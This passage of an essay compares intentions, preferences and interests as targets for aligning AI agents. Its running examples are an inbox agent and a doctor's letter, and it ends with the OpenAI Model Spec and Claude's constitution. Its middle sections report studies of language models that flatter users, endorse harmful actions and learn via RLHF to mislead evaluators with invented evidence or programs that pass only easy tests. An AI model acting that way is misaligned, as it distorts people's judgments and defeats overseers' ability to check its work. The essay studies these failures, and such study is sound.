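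An intention includes a line between success and failure, but a ranking shows only which results are better than others. Suppose a user compares two results, one in which the agent deletes an important contract and one in which it deletes a year of receipts. The user picks the second, but intended neither. Reward models learn from the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every result would fit the same choices equally well, and no particular score marks where a result becomes acceptable. The agent can learn that losing the receipts is better than losing the contract without learning that it should avoid both and ask for help. Letting the user answer "neither" would supply the missing information.

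### Approval after the fact

A person who compares two finished results gives or withholds approval after seeing them. Leike and colleagues call feedback on an agent's behavior "only reactive" because it concerns outcomes that have already occurred, and they worried that it comes too late to prevent harm. It also comes after the user has formed an intention, so the result itself can affect the judgment. For example, the reward model receives the same data whether a user picks an empty inbox over one with five messages left because it better matches what they originally intended or simply because they are relieved to see an empty screen.

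The meaning of a choice depends partly on the question the person is answering. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that people who rate AI systems usually answer a specific question, such as how well a robot achieves its goal or how well a response follows instructions, and describes their answers as judgments of "goodness-of-a-kind". Someone can judge that one knife is better for cutting bread without wanting either knife. Similarly, a user can pick the reply that does what they asked over one they enjoyed more.

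On the most favorable reading of reward modeling, the user's own intention is the standard for judging results. Users must then keep that standard separate from what they happen to like. A chatbot that only collects thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings doesn't require users to make this distinction.

Such ratings also differ from the purchases that interested Samuelson, because a shopper pays for the goods and has to live with them, while a person who picks one of two video clips gives up nothing. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reviews the long-known gap between what people say they prefer and what they do. Actions are also an imperfect guide, since circumstances may force a choice or the person may be trading one value against another. Neither a rating nor a purchase therefore directly shows what someone intended.

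### Flattery and misleading answers

Approval differs from intention most visibly when people like an answer that defeats their purpose in asking. Someone who asks whether a claim is true usually intends to find out, but language models tend to agree with users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, investigated whether human feedback causes sycophancy. They analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. However, people also favored truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points.

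The researchers then tested a reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For each of 266 misconceptions, a user stated the misconception and the reward model scored answers that agreed with the user or corrected them. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually favored a correction that came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred agreement 45 percent of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had selected each flattering answer from 4,096 attempts. Human judges who did not hold the misconceptions generally preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

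In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied tasks with a correct answer, so it was clear what the evaluators wanted. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. Training raised the approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, but barely improved correctness.

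The evaluators were also fooled more often. In one version of the reading task, they accepted 41 percent of wrong answers before the model was trained and 65 percent afterward. Their acceptance rate for wrong programs rose by 18 percentage points. Some answers cited invented evidence, and some faulty programs passed all the tests the evaluators wrote. Wen and colleagues had rewarded the programming model for passing each program's two easiest tests, rather than for direct human approval, because evaluators tended to run only a few simple tests. More time might have helped the evaluators, but a user who delegates work to save time will often check it just as quickly.

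The problem appeared in a widely used product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it was too flattering. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users who tried the update before release had seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt something was slightly off.

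More recent measurements show that people's choices are only part of the explanation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated users' valid claims from invalid ones, because agreeing with a user is often appropriate. A language model graded how strongly each answer agreed with the user. The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

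| Source of the comparisons | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HH-RLHF** | Paid workers playing the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| **Chatbot Arena** | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| **Community Alignment** | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, but it is large on invalid moral claims among people who brought their own questions to Chatbot Arena. These people are the closest of the three groups to the user in the 2018 paper. Annotators in the Community Alignment project, which was designed to study diverse values, slightly preferred less agreement on such claims. The three groups saw different questions and answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of judging one's own conversation, but it does show that preferences about flattery depend heavily on who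 is choosing and in what setting.

Models also learn sycophancy before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After learning to imitate example answers, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

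Different types of flattery also appear at different stages of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that models already deferred to a wrong answer suggested in the question before they had any training as assistants. At that point the models rarely dropped a correct answer because the user objected, but they did so more often in every later version tested. Some of those versions were trained only to imitate answers, so the increase isn't specific to preference training either.

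These results weaken the claim that preference training creates flattery, but they offer little support for using such training to teach intentions, because it did little to remove existing flattery. Sharma and colleagues made a similar point about Claude 2, arguing that a reward model that strongly discouraged flattery should have trained it out. However, Yang and colleagues tested small models and used preference-training methods that have no separate reward model, so their results are only indirect evidence about the 2018 design.

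The leading models still flatter users. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports tests of 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the main chat products of September 2026. Every model gave more considerations for what people were already inclined to do than against it, and flattery showed no upward trend over time.

Users' ratings may not push companies to change this. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared assistants made by giving one model different instructions. When a simulated user kept challenging its answers to factual questions, the assistant told to put accuracy first was right 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the model without special instructions. In one study, 200 people each discussed three public policy questions with one of the assistants. Those who had the more accurate assistant rated it less respectful,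 less satisfying and less trustworthy than others rated the default one.

In a second study, 198 other people used the assistants to get feedback on emails they had written. This task is more relevant to intention because they were trying to write a good email. The quality of their final emails did not differ significantly between assistants, so there is no sign that the more accurate one gave worse help. But the people who discussed policy may have intended to have a pleasant conversation, and the accuracy scores came from a separate test. The ratings therefore show that people can rate a less reliable assistant higher, but not that the participants got less of what they intended. The section "How intentions differ from interests" covers how flattery affects people's lives.

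### The case for preferences as the target

Some researchers would make preferences the alignment target. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell proposed that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. The machine would start out uncertain about what those preferences are and learn about them from human behavior.

The main advantage of preferences over intentions is that, in Russell's sense, preferences cover everything a person might care about, including situations they never planned for. If an airline offers an earlier flight at midnight, a sleeping user has no intention about it but probably has a preference, which the agent may be able to predict from earlier trips. King Midas got what he intended, but he would have preferred to be able to eat. Preferences can also have strengths, which help an agent decide whether a likely benefit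 is worth a small risk of giving offense. The intention to clear an inbox doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable.

Gabriel grants that learning revealed preferences has some practical advantages. An agent can respond in real time, using behavior it can observe, and can take account of what other people want. These advantages apply less to intentions, which people may never act on or mention. But inferring what people want from imperfect behavior remains difficult under Russell's proposal, and intentions are no easier to infer that way.

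### Whether the objections also apply to intentions

Gabriel objects that people reveal preferences only about choices they face, so an agent learns little about their preferences in emergencies. People usually have even fewer intentions than preferences about emergencies, since most people have no plan for most of them. But they can make a plan and state it before an emergency happens, for example by telling an agent to call a neighbor if the smoke alarm goes off while they are away.

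People also have preferences about how others live, including their neighbors' sexuality and private behavior. Gabriel warns that an agent that counted these preferences automatically could restrict other people's freedom. An agent that follows only the user's intentions avoids some of this, because people can disapprove of a neighbor without intending to do anything about it. If the user plans to interfere, the objection still applies in full. The same goes for preferences that harm the person who has them. Gabriel notes that intentions can also be irrational, misinformed or unethical.

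His objection about low expectations applies even more strongly to intentions. He cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may become reconciled to having little. Their choices then understate what they want or deserve. Someone who thinks a better job is out of reach may still prefer one but can't rationally intend to get it, so an agent that served only their intentions would never help them look for one.

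*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* raises the separate problem that some options can't be ranked. A person deciding between a job abroad and staying near aging parents may find neither better, yet not consider them equal. A reward function still has to give each option a number. An intention doesn't require a ranking, because the person can commit to one option without deciding that it is better. But until they commit, an agent that follows intentions has no intention to act on. In such cases, the paper recommends helping the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is best.

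Preferences also change, sometimes without becoming better informed, and it is then unclear whether the agent should serve the old ones or the new ones. Short-lived changes are less of a problem for intentions, since part of their purpose is to keep a person working toward a goal when they would rather do something else. Over several years, however, people abandon intentions too, and the 2018 definition does not specify which ones count.

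An agent may itself change what its user wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction with AI helps construct people's preferences, so satisfying those preferences doesn't by itself show whether an AI respects its users or shapes what they want. Targeting intentions doesn't solve this problem, because an agent can shape those too. An inbox agent could persuade its user that filing every message unread was a sensible plan, then carry out that plan exactly as intended.

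One response is to aim for the preferences a person would have if they were rational and informed. Gabriel accepts that this would avoid many errors, but objects that someone has to choose how to correct the preferences people actually show, and that a well-informed person can still want to harm themselves or others. Skorburg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) reply in *The alignment problem's problem* that he dismisses idealized preferences too quickly. They sketch an account of an idealized observer and an empirical method for approximating that observer's preferences, and argue that this answers his objections. One could correct intentions in the same way, by asking what the user would have planned if they had known that Sam's meeting had moved to nine, but the agent would then be following an intention the user never formed.

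*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes aligning AI systems with standards suited to their roles instead of with preferences. A general-purpose assistant would be held to the standard of a good assistant, who recognizes uncertainty about what the person wants, weighs their deeper values against an immediate request, and may refuse to harm others. The paper argues that much existing training already works this way, since people who rate answers for helpfulness or truthfulness are applying a standard rather than reporting what they want for themselves.

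A good assistant would still spend most of its time doing what the user intends, and would have to learn each user's plans and tastes. But the user would no longer be the only one setting the standard for judging it. When the user asks on Sunday evening for the newsletters they had told the agent to hide, the agent would have to judge whether a good assistant would first remind them of the doctor's letter. The paper leaves society to decide what such standards should be, so the question of whose values count returns even for an agent with only one user.

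## How intentions differ from interests

A person's interests are what is good for them, whether or not they want it or plan to get it. An assistant that brings up a doctor's letter when the user asks for newsletters is looking after the user's interests.

Philosophers often sort competing theories of what is good for a person into three kinds, as Derek Parfit did in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists count only experiences of pleasure and pain. Desire theorists hold that people are well off when they get what they want, or what they would want if they were better informed. On objective accounts, some things are good for people even if they neither enjoy nor want them. In the case of the letter, a hedonist would weigh the user's dread of opening it against the pain of an untreated illness. A desire theorist would ask whether the user wants to stay healthy more than they want to avoid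 the letter. On an objective account, the user's health counts even if the user doesn't care about it. According to Gabriel, the most widespread accounts of well-being include objective goods such as health, security, education, relationships, self-worth and autonomy.

On all three accounts, people can intend things that are bad for them. A plan can bring a person less pleasure, frustrate their stronger desires or ruin their health.

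### Faithfully carrying out a bad intention

Under the 2018 definition, an agent is aligned if it behaves as the user intends, even if the user's intentions rest on a mistake or carrying them out would harm someone.

Suppose a user tells the inbox agent to delete everything from a company called Northgate, which they believe is an advertiser. Northgate manages their pension, and one of its messages asks for a signature by Friday. If the agent deletes the messages, it does what the user intended. Leike and colleagues can address many such cases because they require that a solution avoid harmful side effects. Missing the pension deadline would be a side effect of deleting the messages, and it would conflict with the user's larger plans. An agent that knows what Northgate does could therefore ask before deleting anything and still follow the user's intentions.

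This reply doesn't help if nobody knows the relevant fact. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a pharmaceutical company improve a protein interaction for a treatment. The work may be harmless given everything known at the time. But if a new pathogen turns out to rely on a closely related interaction, the same capability could be used to do harm. Even a perfect understanding of the company's intentions would not have revealed this risk.

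People can also intend things that harm themselves. For example, a user might tell the agent to file anything from the doctor's office where the user won't see it. Gabriel gives four reasons why people want things that harm them: they may be unaware of the consequences, suffer from addiction, want to hurt themselves, or discount the future too steeply. Giving them more information helps only with the first.

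Steep discounting can turn a good intention into a bad one as the moment approaches. In a common formula for hyperbolic discounting, something worth $A$ that is $D$ days away feels as though it were worth $A/(1 + kD)$, where $k$ measures impatience. Let $k = 1$, and suppose that calling the doctor costs 4 units of dread on the day and brings 12 units of relief five days later. Ten days ahead, the call feels worth making:

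$$\frac{12}{1 + 15} - \frac{4}{1 + 10} \approx 0.39.$$

On the day itself, it doesn't:

$$\frac{12}{1 + 5} - 4 = -2.$$

The user sincerely plans to call and then puts it off. An agent would serve their interests by holding them to the earlier plan, because following their latest intention means helping them hide the letter.

Leike and colleagues say that some outcomes are "so costly that the agent needs to avoid them altogether", such as a robot injuring someone or a cooking robot using poisonous ingredients. A missed diagnosis could be just as costly, but they treat unacceptable outcomes as accidents. They ask how an agent can learn about dangers without experiencing them, and how it can stay safe when conditions change or someone tampers with its inputs. A reward model and any side-constraints learned from this user would both reflect the user's wish to keep the letter hidden. Someone else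 would have to declare the outcome unacceptable, which raises the question of whose preferences count.

The cooking robot could also harm others by doing what its user intends. If the user wants to poison a dinner guest, the robot would add the poison. The requirement to avoid side effects doesn't apply, because the guest's death is the goal. The only remaining defense is that Leike and colleagues excluded the question of when an agent should disobey. They also said they were aiming for a "minimal viable product" rather than a solution to every safety problem, and compared this to physicists being able to send people to the moon without a unified theory of the forces of nature.

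The exclusion is consistent, but it means that calling a system "aligned" in the 2018 sense does not imply approval. Großmann argues for keeping the two ideas apart, since an aligned system can cause harm and a misaligned one may cause none. OpenAI made a similar distinction in earlier versions of its Model Spec, which listed misaligned goals and harmful instructions as separate risks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Better alignment with the user does not reduce the risk from harmful instructions, and it would make the poisoner's robot follow orders more reliably.

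### Interests as a limit on intentions

Gabriel accepts that people should have considerable scope to direct AI through their intentions, but he thinks there may be reasons to limit the role of intentions however well an AI follows them. One possible reason is that some intentions may be irrational. Some philosophers hold that it is irrational to devote one's life to counting blades of grass at the expense of health and relationships, because the goal is worthless. Others deny that rationality applies to goals, and those who think it does disagree about which goals are rational.

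Gabriel finds less disagreement about interests. Most people accept that well-being has core elements, and economists who study human development have found some agreement across cultures about the capabilities people need to flourish. An AI that respected these interests would not help people harm themselves and would be less likely to harm others. He therefore suggests, as a rough condition for acceptable AI, that it should not harm human interests.

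Treating the user's interests as a limit requires much less of an agent than making them the target. An agent that aimed to maximize the user's well-being might cancel their evening plans to get them more sleep, while one that treats interests only as a limit clears the inbox as asked and objects only to hiding the letter.

Gabriel does not think interests alone are enough. Stealing may be in a person's interest without being permissible, and it could be wrong to punish an innocent scapegoat even if this would prevent violence and benefit society. An account of interests also has to specify whether future people and animals count, and it may overlook things that matter for their own sake, such as the natural environment. He therefore prefers moral principles that combine a person's direction with objective constraints.

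His two examples of this structure give opposite answers about the doctor's letter. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859), leaves people free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else, so the user may ignore the letter. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots must obey people unless doing so would harm a human or allow one to come to harm, so a robot would have to refuse to hide the letter if it thought the user was ill. The choice between the two depends on whether an agent should protect people from themselves.

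### The case for serving unwise intentions

Paternalism is interfering with someone's choices for their own good. Mill objected to it partly because people know far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else does. A user's inbox may show an agent that a doctor's letter has gone unanswered for a month, but not that the user has already seen another doctor.

Mill allowed an exception for mistakes. If someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, a bystander may pull them back, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. Stopping the user from deleting the pension messages is similar, since it helps them do what they were trying to do. But if the person knows about the danger and wants to cross anyway, Mill thought others should only warn them.

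A calculation shows how an agent's uncertainty supports Mill's view. Imagine that 1 plan in 100 would seriously harm the user, and that an agent classifies both harmful and harmless plans correctly 95 percent of the time. Among 10,000 plans, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones, but also 5 percent of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is 495. The share of flagged plans that are harmless is therefore

$$\frac{495}{495 + 95} \approx 84\%.$$

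An agent that blocks every plan it flags will usually be wrong. If it only warns users, 95 get a chance to reconsider and the other 495 read an unnecessary sentence.

An agent can judge someone's health correctly without knowing what is best for them overall. Autonomy is one of the goods on Gabriel's list, so overriding a person's choice damages one of their interests to protect another. The loss of autonomy is small if an agent delays an email for a minute, but large if it decides whom someone may write to.

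Paternalism by AI would also give developers unusual power, because a popular model could press the same idea of a good life on hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company does not want control of AI concentrated in the hands of a few. A model that overruled its users based on its developer's view of their interests would concentrate control in that way.

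These arguments are weaker when the user is a child or in a crisis, or when the harm is irreversible. In ordinary cases, users can also ask for protection in advance, like the user who had the agent hide newsletters until the letter was answered. The agent then holds them to their own decision, but it must still judge whether a change of mind on Sunday is a lapse or a reconsideration.

### Advice that people like and advice that helps them

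Warning users and then deferring to them works only if the warnings are honest. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how AI flattery affects people who ask for personal advice. They first tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51 percent of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47 percent of a separate set of harmful actions, which included lying and forging a signature.

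The news site The Decoder describes a case from the study in which someone asked whether it was all right to have hung their trash on a tree in a park with no trash cans. The most popular human answer explained that visitors were supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a conflict taken from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight turns. All participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table shows how much higher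 or lower the ratings were among people who got the approving version.

| Experiment | People | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Imagined conflict, varying the tone of the reply** | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| **Imagined conflict, varying the stated source** | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| **Real conflict, live chat** | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People nevertheless rated the approving replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the live chats, they also trusted the approving AI more and were 13 percent more inclined to return to it. In the experiment they added after their 2025 preprint, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the reply less if they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgment just as much. Knowing that advice comes from a machine may therefore do little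 to protect people from its influence.

The comparison had no neutral condition because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so the differences show how approval compares with disapproval, not with getting no advice. The main results concern what people said they were willing to do. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received approval.

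Cheng and colleagues did not measure well-being directly. A person who was in the right may gain nothing by apologizing, and for the real conflicts the researchers had only one side of the story. The conclusion that flattery served people badly depends on assuming that taking responsibility and repairing relationships is usually good for them. That assumption is plausible, particularly on objective accounts of well-being. Flattery may also have gone against some participants' intentions, since people often seek advice to get a view that challenges their own. Either way, a reward model trained on the participants' ratings would learn to score flattering replies higher, and Cheng and colleagues think such training has probably already made models more flattering.

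### Well-being in the Model Spec and Claude's constitution

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to consider people's well-being without taking decisions away from them. OpenAI reorganized its guidance around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026. Models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's agency and act with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected.

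Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's most direct passage on paternalism. OpenAI warns that a model that optimizes for immediate approval is of little use in situations its users didn't anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines their agency. In its example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help them reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision they have already made. If they still want to send the email after thinking it over, the decision is theirs. The user's interests thus affect the outcome by giving the user a reason to change their intention, and the model does not act on those interests against the user's will.

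The new version also lets users explicitly waive the requirement to control side effects, which used to be a root-level rule. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though it may make little practical difference. OpenAI still sets safety boundaries that users cannot remove, so a model that follows users' intentions would not help a poisoner.

In Claude's constitution, Anthropic says that being helpful includes respecting people's right to make decisions about their own lives and caring about their long-term well-being. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to. By that standard, the greater desire to return that Cheng and colleagues measured would not count as success. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so someone who is trying to learn programming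 may need different help from someone who only wants a working program.

Anthropic also regards moralizing and paternalism as disrespectful. If a user wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally favor their autonomy over their welfare. This is close to Mill's position and to OpenAI's advice about the angry email.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ more in method than in how they would handle most such requests. OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue. Mowshowitz thinks the October update may have widened this difference. He also criticizes many of OpenAI's new examples because several considerations all favor the same answer, so a model can't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is fairly easy, since a short pause does little harm and the user can then decide. It is harder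 to know what an agent should do when a user has read two reminders about the doctor's letter and asks not to see a third.
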